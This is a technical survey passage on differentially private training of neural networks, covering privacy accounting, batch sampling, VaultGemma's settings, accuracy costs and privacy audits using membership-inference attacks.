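A neural network satisfies neither assumption. Its loss has many valleys, and nothing limits the size of its gradients in advance. Abadi and colleagues enforced a limit by clipping the gradients. The many valleys don't affect the privacy guarantee, because its proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. However, the theorem on how close the method gets to the best solution no longer applies, so people have to train the private model to find out how well it works.

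### What random batches add

Random batches strengthen the guarantee because an attacker doesn't know whether a given example took part in a step. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling.

Suppose a step would be ε-private, with δ = 0, if a certain woman's example were sure to be in the batch. Compare the dataset that contains her example with the one that doesn't. With probability 1 − q the step leaves her out, and the output has the same distribution as if she were not in the dataset. With probability q it includes her, and no output becomes more than e^ε times as likely. Averaging the two cases, any set of outputs is at most

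1 − q + q·e^ε = 1 + q(e^ε − 1)

times as likely with her example in the dataset as without it, and the bound in the other direction is no worse. The step therefore has an effective ε of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and q = 1%, this comes to 0.017. When δ is above zero, it shrinks to qδ.

For small ε, sampling multiplies the privacy loss by roughly q. The reduction is much smaller when the noise is weak. A step at ε = 10 with q = 1% still has an effective ε of about 5.4, because the step reveals so much on the rare occasions when it includes the example. The reduction also depends on keeping the batches secret. If an attacker learns which examples were in which batch, the full ε applies to every step that included his target.

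### Adding up the steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and the trainer must total their privacy losses. Abadi and colleagues found that advanced composition gave totals that were much too high, because it uses only each step's ε and δ and ignores the shape of the noise. They invented the moments accountant, which also uses that shape.

The method tracks the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities, known as the privacy loss, which adds up over successive steps. For a range of positive numbers λ, the accountant computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss), for each step. These values can simply be added over the steps. A standard inequality then limits how often the total loss can exceed ε, giving

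δ = e^(α(λ) − λε),

and the trainer uses whichever λ gives the best result.

Abadi and colleagues used q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs. Their ε can be estimated by hand. When q is small, one step has α(λ) ≈ λ(λ + 1)q²/(2σ²), so 10,000 steps have about 0.031·λ(λ + 1). Solving for ε gives 0.031(λ + 1) + 11.5/λ, where 11.5 is ln(1/δ). The best choice is λ ≈ 19, which gives ε ≈ 1.2. The exact calculation gives 1.26, and advanced composition gives 9.34. After 400 epochs the figures are 2.55 and 24.22. At 100 epochs, the exact calculation lowers the bound on the ratio of probabilities from about 11,000 to 3.5 for the same training run with the same noise. The ε that a trainer reports is an upper limit on the privacy loss, and a better proof can lower it without changing the model.

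In 2017 Ilya Mironov, a co-author of the 2016 paper, turned these moments into a privacy definition called Rényi differential privacy. The trainer keeps a separate limit for each λ, adds the limits over the steps, and converts them to ε and δ only at the end. The conversion loses some precision, which newer accounting methods avoid by using the privacy-loss distribution, the full list of possible losses with their probabilities. These methods store one step's distribution on a fine grid, combine it numerically with itself for every step, and read off δ for any chosen ε. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting gives an ε below 3.43, and the privacy-loss distribution gives one below 1.96.

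None of these methods accounts for discarded training runs. Practitioners usually try many learning rates and batch sizes and keep the best model, and each trial on the private data reveals something about the data. The simple remedy is to add up the privacy loss from every trial, though Abadi and colleagues note that other rules give a smaller total when only the best result matters. They also fixed the number of steps and the noise level in advance, because choosing these during training requires a more careful analysis.

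### Random batches in proofs, shuffled batches in code

The accountants described so far assume that every example enters every batch independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch and cuts it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues stated that they built their batches by shuffling but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later users of the method also shuffled their data but reported the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

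Shuffling has practical advantages over Poisson sampling. Poisson sampling needs quick access to examples scattered across the dataset, which is inefficient when the data don't fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, and some software must recompile the program whenever the size changes. Google's TPU chips accept only batches of a fixed size.

The design of the software libraries also made the mismatch easy to miss. The main open-source ones are TensorFlow Privacy, Opacus (for PyTorch) and JAX Privacy. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) proposed a modular design that separates the calculation of the final guarantee from the training code. This made sense because training often estimates many quantities from the same examples, such as the gradients of different layers, and each tolerates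 noise differently. But an accountant that receives only q, σ and the number of steps cannot check how the training program formed its batches. TensorFlow Privacy reminds users of the sampling assumption, and Opacus offers Poisson sampling, though it works well only for data that the program can read in any order. Researchers have since found other implementation errors by attacking the trained models.

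In 2024 Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling can give a much weaker privacy guarantee than Poisson sampling. In the setting with σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling barely improved privacy. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

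Shuffling leaks more than Poisson sampling because its batches are not independent. Every example is in exactly one batch per epoch, and every batch has the same size. If all examples except the target have identical clipped gradients, the batches made up only of those examples have the same total, apart from noise, and the batch that holds the target's place has a different one. An attacker can use this difference to work out where the target is, which removes the uncertainty that lets sampling protect privacy. With Poisson sampling, the attacker learns nothing from the other batches about where the target is.

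This is a worst-case result, and real gradients are never so uniform. At large enough values of ε, shuffling even has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measures the leakage from shuffled training by attacking it, and reports gaps between that leakage and the Poisson guarantee for a worst-case attacker. A trainer who shuffles but reports the Poisson figure is therefore claiming a guarantee that nobody has proved for that run and that is sometimes false.

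*Scalable DP-SGD*, by Chua and colleagues, proposes a remedy called truncated Poisson sampling. The trainer sets a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one, fills small batches with dummy examples that have zero weight, and drops random examples from batches that are too large. A small correction to the privacy analysis accounts for the dropped examples. In the paper's experiments, models trained with Poisson sampling and with shuffling performed about equally well for the same σ. When the privacy analysis matched the sampling method actually used, shuffling did worse at small ε, even with the most favourable ε that the paper's bounds allowed.

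### The settings of VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with DP-SGD from the start. Its developers, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest openly released model of its kind. It performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The developers published enough settings to reconstruct most of the privacy calculation.

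| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Training steps | 100,000 |

The training data contained about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The probability that a sequence enters a given batch is 517,989 divided by 12.7 billion, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Over 100,000 steps, each sequence is used about four times on average.

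The noise in each step is weak, with a standard deviation in any one direction of only 0.61 times the largest contribution a single sequence can make. If an attacker knew that a sequence could only have been in one particular batch, the formula for Gaussian noise would give ε ≈ 11 at VaultGemma's δ. If he knew four such batches, it would give ε ≈ 25. Nearly all of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which of the 100,000 steps used the sequence.

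The choice of accountant matters just as much. The amplification formula reduces the ε of 11 for one step to about 1.4, and adding this up over 100,000 steps gives a meaningless total of 140,000. Sinha and colleagues used an accountant based on privacy-loss distributions, which gives 2.0. Their neighbouring datasets differ in one sequence, which is either present or replaced by a blank with a gradient of zero. This is close to adding or removing a record.

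Such large batches require a lot of hardware. Training ran on 2,048 chips, each handling four sequences at a time and adding up gradients over 64 rounds for every update. This gave room for 524,288 sequences per step, about 6,300 more than the expected batch size. Under Poisson sampling the batch size has a standard deviation of only about 720, so batches almost never overflow, and about 1% of the places are empty on average. Sinha and colleagues used truncated Poisson sampling and drew the batches while training ran, with no noticeable delay. They also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed enough computing power for larger batches.

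By this estimate, VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/n, which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, when it should be far below it. The published ε and δ alone would therefore not exclude an algorithm that reveals one random sequence in every run. Gaussian noise does not fail in that way, and the same training run satisfies smaller values of δ at larger values of ε. Publishing the whole curve of ε against δ would have shown whether the guarantee excludes such an algorithm.

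The privacy unit, a single training sequence, is a bigger limitation. One sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may cover many sequences. The developers also repeated documents from the better sources, in some cases up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a short text that appears in seven sequences, the group rule gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 1 in 8,000. If a person's details appear on hundreds of web pages, the theorem gives no meaningful protection for the details that those pages share. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and came from Google's earlier, non-private models.

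### How little noise is possible

With σ = 0.614, VaultGemma uses less noise than the 2016 experiments, where σ was between 2 and 8. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, study how much further it could fall. They consider one epoch of shuffled training, divided into M steps, and prove that at least one of two inequalities must hold:

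σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Here κ measures how much better an attacker can do than random guessing at telling whether an example was in the data. It is 0 if the attacker can only guess, and it cannot exceed about 0.71.

The proof uses a simple attack. The attacker knows every other example's clipped gradient, so he can subtract these from each noisy total and divide what remains by the noise's standard deviation. This leaves M numbers. If the target was not in the data, all of them are standard Gaussian noise. If it was, and its gradient reached the clipping limit, one of them is higher by 1/σ. The attacker looks only at the largest number. The largest of M standard Gaussian values is typically just below √(2 ln M), so the shift stands out when 1/σ is larger than √(2 ln M), meaning σ is below 1/√(2 ln M).

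For M = 5,000 steps, which is about one epoch on 1.3 million images in batches of 256, ln M is 8.52 and the noise threshold is 1/√17.03, or 0.24. Below that threshold, κ is at least 0.32, and the attacker can identify the right dataset about 73% of the time when both are equally likely beforehand. Any ε that the trainer reports must then be at least about 0.97. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows and is still 0.17 at 23 million steps. Ertan and van Dijk prove the same threshold for Poisson sampling, with the lower limit on κ multiplied by about 0.63.

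Noise at the threshold is far too little for a good guarantee. On a dataset of house-number photographs with M = 4,721, it gives an ε of at least 26.9 after one epoch and 306 after 25. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. A small image classifier trained for ten epochs in batches of 128 fell from 80.1% accuracy to 40.4%, although Ertan and van Dijk had tuned its other settings for training without noise and were not trying to get the best private result. With batches of 512, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.8%.

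These results are less discouraging for private training than the paper's title suggests. The theorem limits σ, but accuracy depends largely on the noise relative to the batch size, which a trainer with enough data and chips can reduce by using larger batches. VaultGemma's sampling probability corresponds to about 24,500 steps per epoch, for which the threshold is 0.22. Its noise multiplier is nearly three times that, so the theorem did not restrict its training. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the definition's attacker, who sees every noisy update, and not to DP-SGD as an algorithm. They suggest privacy definitions with a weaker attacker, which would bring back the difficulties of that assumption.

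### Training without random sampling

Some trainers cannot sample at random. A company that trains a model on its customers' phones, for example, must use whichever phones are available. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for such cases that correlates the noise of different steps so that much of it cancels out. With a fixed learning rate, the parameters after any step depend on the running total of all the gradients so far, so the noise in that total is what matters. Suppose training makes one pass over the data in 1,024 steps. With independent noise of standard deviation σC in each step, the noise in the running total reaches about 32σC by the end. The method instead adds noise to the gradient totals of blocks of steps, of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Each example falls in 11 blocks, so each block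 needs noise √11 times as large for the same guarantee. But any running total is the sum of at most ten blocks, so its noise is never more than about 10.5σC. The guarantee does not depend on the order of the data or on keeping the batches secret. But the trainer gives up amplification, which provides most of the privacy for a run like VaultGemma's. Several passes over the data make the calculation harder, because one person's contributions then fall in more blocks, and the trainer has to limit how often each person takes part.

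## Experiments on the accuracy lost to private training

Researchers measure the accuracy lost to private training by training one model with clipping and noise and a similar one without, then comparing the two on fresh test examples. The gap depends heavily on how much the trainer can draw on resources outside the private data.

### Small photographs and hand-made features

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two standard collections of small images, with δ = 10⁻⁵ throughout. One of them, MNIST, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network classified 98.3% of the test digits correctly without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, where it made about six times as many mistakes as without privacy.

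CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, such as ships, cats and dogs. The private network scored 73% at ε = 8, 70% at ε = 4 and 67% at ε = 2, compared with about 80% for the version without noise. That comparison understates the loss, because both versions took their convolutional layers from a network trained on public images. The same design can reach about 86% when all its layers are trained on CIFAR-10, and the best non-private networks of the time reached about 96.5%.

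Four years later, privately trained networks still did worse than a much older technique. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, used ScatterNet, a fixed formula that turns an image into measurements, such as how strongly its edges run in each of eight directions. ScatterNet needs no training and processes each image separately, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss. Tramèr and Boneh then trained small models on the measurements with DP-SGD.

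| Private training on CIFAR-10 | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network learning from the pixels (best earlier result known to Tramèr and Boneh) | 7.53 | 66.2% |
| Linear model on ScatterNet measurements | 3 | 67.0% |
| Neural network on ScatterNet measurements | 3 | 69.3% |
| Model using features learned from public ImageNet photographs | 2 | 92.7% |

At ε = 2.6, the linear model, which only takes a weighted sum of the measurements, matched the earlier network's accuracy of 66.2%. The bound on the ratio of probabilities fell from about 1,900 for the earlier network to about 13. Without noise the linear model reached 71.1%, so private training lowered its accuracy by only about five points. Using hand-made features lowered accuracy much more, since ordinary networks that learn their own features score far above 71%.

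Tramèr and Boneh attribute the advantage of hand-made features to faster learning. Private training has to take small steps, and ε limits how many it can take. With small steps, private and ordinary training progress at a similar rate, and both progress much faster from ScatterNet's measurements than from raw pixels. A private network learning from pixels needed about ten times as much data to beat the hand-made features. Tramèr and Boneh supplied it by adding 500,000 labelled photographs, but few hospitals could add scans on that scale.

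*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025), a later theoretical analysis of a two-layer network, reaches the compatible conclusion that private training can pick up a useful feature only if the feature stands out more clearly from the random detail in the data than ordinary training requires. In the same network, if ordinary training memorises random detail, private training does too. This qualifies the suggestion, from a 2016 result by Abadi and colleagues, that privacy prevents overfitting. Their private networks had scored about as well on test images as on training images.

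Accuracy scores cannot confirm the ε reported with them. If a programming error left out the noise, the accounting software would compute the same ε, and the model would probably score higher. Tramèr and Boneh, like most researchers before them, also left discarded training runs out of ε, though they tried many settings on the private images. They argue that a full count is hard because even the choice of network design draws on earlier work with the same images. They searched similarly for both kinds of model, so their comparison is fair, but no one has proved that the whole process satisfies ε = 3.

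### Starting from a model trained on the web

Outside data can help a great deal on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph. Among the private results listed in *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), the best without outside data is 39.39% accuracy at ε = 8, while ordinary networks trained on the same images exceed 86%. With outside data, De and colleagues reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5, a much stricter guarantee, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022). They credit larger models, more computing power and more pretraining data. A later group started from a model trained on four billion web images and reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

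These results come from training in two stages. The trainer first pretrains a model without noise on public data, usually from the web, then fine-tunes it on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. Because the model has already learned edges, shapes or grammar, it has little left to learn during the noisy stage. The ε covers only the fine-tuning data.

In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to turn structured records into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences on a scale of 0 to 100. At ε = 6.8 the smallest model scored 38.5 and the largest 43.8, compared with 48.1 without privacy. They found that larger models start out better and keep more of their accuracy under noise.

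Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming software, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter code-completion model on the company's own code. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) report three quality scores in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*. On ChrF++, which compares the suggested code with the real code, the model scored 69.3 before fine-tuning, 74.8 after private fine-tuning and 75.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning achieved about 92% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on this score, but only 70–73% on the other two. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the private and ordinary versions statistically insignificant, although the reported margins of error overlap only for ChrF++.

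It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss came from noise, because the private model reached its limit on ε after 80,000 examples, while the ordinary model trained on 8 million. The limit was also loose. At about 30, it allows an output to be ten trillion times more likely with a given example than without it, so the evidence for this model's privacy comes from an attack experiment, not from the theorem.

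### Whether web data count as public

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such models private, because the public data they were pretrained on can include information that people posted for another purpose or that others posted about them without asking. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A customer named Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is", and the model completes it correctly. The company could truthfully answer that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that Peter W. published the number himself years earlier in a report to the government. The company is hypothetical, but GPT-2 does reproduce this man's number. Its training data also included a transcript of a private online chat, whose participants probably did not know anyone had recorded it.

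The theorem holds despite this objection. Neighbouring datasets differ in one customer's messages, the starting model is the same for both, and the bound on what the messages reveal applies whatever the starting model has memorised. Tramèr and colleagues agree that differential privacy is not technically at fault, but they worry about calling such a model "private". If people see it print their addresses, they may also stop trusting differential privacy where an organisation applies it to all the data it collects, as in a census.

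Tramèr and colleagues doubt that companies could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to sort their own data into protected and unprotected kinds. They also dispute the argument that the harm came from publishing the phone number, not from training on it. Their example is doxing, in which somebody gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place, causing harm even if every detail was already online. A company could meet part of the objection by stating plainly which data its ε covers, but Peter W.'s number would still be in the model.

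They also object to the tests. All ten CIFAR-10 categories are also ImageNet categories, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before private training begins. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which gives those images perfect privacy (ε = 0). In some experiments the "public" data were four billion images that Google has never released, while the "private" data were ImageNet, which any researcher may download. High scores on such tests may be poor evidence of performance on hospital records, which barely resemble anything on the web. One strong web-trained model scored 59.6% on a medical image test where guessing would score about 50%.

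The best evidence that web pretraining may carry over to sensitive fields comes from Berrada and colleagues, who privately fine-tuned web-pretrained models on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this evidence in a revised version of their own paper, but they note that it covers few datasets. The work also lacks a private model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the web images helped.

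Pretraining also favours very large models, which a hospital or a phone may be unable to run. Users must then send their own data to a cloud service, which can expose them even if the model protects the people in its training data. Since Tramèr and colleagues first raised this concern, capable models have become available at much smaller sizes.

### Pretraining with privacy from the start

A trainer can avoid the dispute over web data by using DP-SGD for pretraining too. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to do this most efficiently. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with none. They measured the noise as σ divided by the number of sequences in the batch. From these runs they could predict the loss for other combinations of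 ε, dataset size and batch size. The method assumes that, as far as privacy is concerned, batch size affects learning only through this ratio. McKenna and colleagues think it may underestimate the benefit of large batches.

The computing cost of training is roughly

6 × parameters × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model means smaller batches or fewer steps. The usual advice for ordinary training is to process about 20 tokens per parameter. Private training needs large batches to outweigh the noise, as De and colleagues and others had already found, so more of the budget should go to processing data. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, which makes the best model some 10 to 50 times smaller than it would be without privacy.

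Extra computing also stops helping after a certain point. With text from 100 million people, one sequence each, and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model has 114 million parameters. After that, only more people or a larger ε would make much difference. Ordinary training has shown no such limit. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection, the best way to divide the computing budget is closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Training a billion-parameter model optimally at ε of about 10 would require text from about a billion people and 10²³ operations.

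Google used the scaling laws, with a few refinements, to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model. Its settings imply that training took about 3 × 10²³ operations and 53,000 tokens per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computing budget would have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. The laws predicted the model's final loss to within 1%.

They do not say how good a model with that loss will be at anything in particular. *VaultGemma* compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2:

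| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, ε ≤ 2 | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

HellaSwag offers four answers, so guessing gives 25%. VaultGemma scores 14 points above that, GPT-2 scores 23 above and Gemma 3 scores 36 above. The gap on SIQA is small partly because both scores are low, since guessing among its three answers gives 33%. VaultGemma was trained on the data used for the earlier Gemma 2 models, so some of its gap with Gemma 3 may come from differences other than privacy.

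VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. The estimate seems slightly generous, because GPT-2 dates from 2019, six years before VaultGemma, and still scores higher on HellaSwag. The estimate also compares models of similar size, and the lag would probably be longer if they were matched by training compute instead.

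VaultGemma's developers also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. They took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of their samples, but VaultGemma reproduced none. If the samples were representative, this suggests with 95% confidence that the model would reproduce fewer than about 3 in a million sequences. Its training data hold about 12.7 billion sequences, so it could still reproduce as many as 38,000. The privacy theorem covers every sequence and every method of attack, but its bound is looser than the test result.

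In 2026, researchers examining a privately pretrained model still chose VaultGemma. JetBrains's model has four times as many parameters, but it was not pretrained privately.

### Losses that averages hide

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduces accuracy much more for groups with few examples in the data, a difference that an average score does not show. A model that classified faces by gender was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. They found the same pattern in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis.

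Clipping and noise both contribute. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients tend to be longer and clipping shortens them more. In the toy batch from the previous section, clipping shortened one gradient from length 10 to length 1 and left the gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. A rare group also adds few gradients to each batch, so the noise hides more of what they have in common.

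The definition requires some of this unequal loss. At ε = 1, a group of three people can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 20, so a private model cannot reliably learn something that only those three show. But the definition allows a model to learn about a group as large as 3,000, so any loss there comes from DP-SGD. Researchers soon looked for ways to prevent the unequal loss, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020).

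Average scores can also hide false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that dated from after GPT-J's pretraining data ended, and the rest were a random sample. The researchers then had the model write those 355 articles from their titles, split the results into single claims, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article.

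| Share of claims that were correct | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most of the gain from fine-tuning, and all of it on the AI articles at ε = 8. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, did not show this loss. It measures how badly a model predicts the next word on average, and at ε = 16 the private model often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while making more false claims.

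Ramesh and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in hallucination, or false statements that a model presents as fact. For fine-tuning, their figures fit a milder description, in which the private models learned few of the new facts and wrote articles anyway. The researchers found no significant damage to what GPT-J had learned in pretraining. The automatic checker agreed only weakly to moderately with five graduate students who rated claims from 30 of the AI articles, but the students still found the private model less reliable. In the better articles, the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

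Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma's claims about the science topics were correct 39.5% of the time, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. The articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 could not have. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Private fine-tuning flattened GPT-J's predictions in this way, more so at smaller ε, but that alone does not prove the flattening caused the errors.

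They also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and repeated each between 1 and 60 times per pass over the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even those facts, which it met 900 times in all. The definition is supposed to hide a fact found in a single example, but here DP-SGD also kept the model from learning facts that were repeated hundreds of times. The data contained only five facts at each frequency, about 580 sentences per pass, which is far too few for the large batches that private training needs. The thresholds would probably be lower in a large collection of text.

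## Experiments that attack privately trained models

An attack on a finished model can show that the training program left out its noise, which an accuracy score cannot. Most such tests use membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers had already studied similar attacks on genetic data when Shokri and colleagues applied them to machine learning in 2017 and gave them this name. A correct guess can itself do harm, for instance if all the records came from one HIV clinic. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the data can't recover its contents either, so a method that defeats membership inference also defeats more ambitious attacks.

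### Turning an attack into a measurement

A privacy audit uses this attack to measure ε. The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra record, called a canary, then trains many models with the canary and many without it. The auditor then guesses whether each model was trained with the canary. The simplest rule is to guess that it was if the model's loss on the canary is below some threshold, because models usually make smaller errors on examples from their own training data. The true positive rate is the share of models trained with the canary that the auditor identifies correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of models trained without it that the auditor wrongly guesses were trained with it.

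Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on these two rates gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose the rule correctly identifies 20% of the models trained with the canary and wrongly flags 1% of those trained without it. The ratio is 20, so if δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A trainer who had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong.

Auditors estimate both rates from a limited number of models, so they replace the true positive rate with a cautiously low figure and the false positive rate with a cautiously high one. With 1,000 models of each kind, 200 hits and 10 false alarms, the usual 95% limits are 17.6% and 1.8%, and the lower bound on ε falls to about 2.3. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, it is only about 0.8. The number of models also caps this bound. Even if an attack guesses correctly for all 1,000 models of each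 kind, the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 5.6. Contradicting a claim of ε = 8 this way would take about 11,000 models of each kind, even with a perfect attack.

### Stronger attackers and higher measurements

Clipping and noise hide an ordinary record well, so it makes a poor canary. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed records that would be easier to detect after DP-SGD. They placed the canary along the direction in which the training data varied least, so that the other examples would mask its effect as little as possible. They inserted up to eight copies and divided the measured ε by the number of copies, as the rule for groups requires. For a small network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, they measured an ε of at least 0.46, while ordinary membership inference gave 0.04. The true ε for that training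 method therefore lay between 0.46 and 4. Better accounting had already reduced the proven ε for DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000, and Jagielski and colleagues concluded that another gain of that size was impossible.

They also noticed that a network's starting parameters affect how much it leaks. In their experiments on clothing photographs, again at a proven ε of 4, the best measurement was 0.89 when every model started from the same parameters and 0.54 when each started from random ones, as is usual. The proofs cover any fixed starting point, so the proven ε is no lower when the starting parameters are random.

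The proofs also allow the attacker to see the parameters after every step and to insert any gradient. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested six attackers of increasing strength to find out which of these powers matter. The weakest could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. At a proven ε of 4 on CIFAR-10, it recognised 1.7% of the models trained with the record and wrongly flagged 0.2% of those trained without it. The ratio of these rates suggests an ε of about 2.1, but with only 17 hits and 2 false alarms, the lower confidence bound is only 0.31.

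The strongest attacker saw every step, inserted its own gradient, and chose the dataset and the training settings. Nasr and colleagues labelled the images as the untrained network already classified them, so that the ordinary examples had gradients of almost zero, and set the learning rate to zero so that the network never changed. The noisy totals then contained little besides the noise and the inserted gradient, and the measured ε was 3.6. Nobody would train a useful network this way, but the theorem covers this case, so better accounting cannot lower the proven ε much further. A trainer who wants a smaller ε must add noise or assume a weaker attacker.

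Attackers who saw every intermediate model did only slightly better than those who saw just the last one. Inserting a gradient instead of a record helped them more, so the researchers suggested that a proof covering only attackers who insert records might give a smaller ε.

Two years later, in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) came close to the proven value on ordinary photographs, using two training runs instead of thousands. They treated every training step as a separate trial, in which they computed two noisy totals, added a canary gradient to one, and measured how far each total pointed in the canary's direction. After rescaling, these measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 and 1.

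A direct count of errors is slow because ε and δ depend on rare events in the tails of these curves. In one test, it took 100 million observations for the direct count to approach the proven value. But the distance between the curves, relative to their width, determines the tails, and the auditor can estimate it from common scores. This took only 1,000 observations. The researchers then used a privacy accountant to add up the steps. On CIFAR-10, with 95% intervals of the same type for both methods, they measured:

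| Proven ε | Measured by counting errors directly | Measured using the known shape of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 5.07 | 7.09 |

The faster method is valid only if the noise has the assumed shape. Nasr and colleagues also used the same scores to choose their decision thresholds and to calculate ε. They acknowledge that this common practice makes the bound technically invalid.

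They used the method to test whether clipping alone protects privacy, as some researchers had supposed. They trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, clipping the gradients but adding no noise. At a clipping norm of 1, the measured ε was at least 26.8, so clipping alone gave essentially no protection.

### Bugs that audits have found

If the measured ε is higher than the claimed one, the proof or the code is wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis et al., 2022) found such a case in Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of the network. The variant's designers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, whereas Abadi and colleagues' network had reached 95% at ε = 2.

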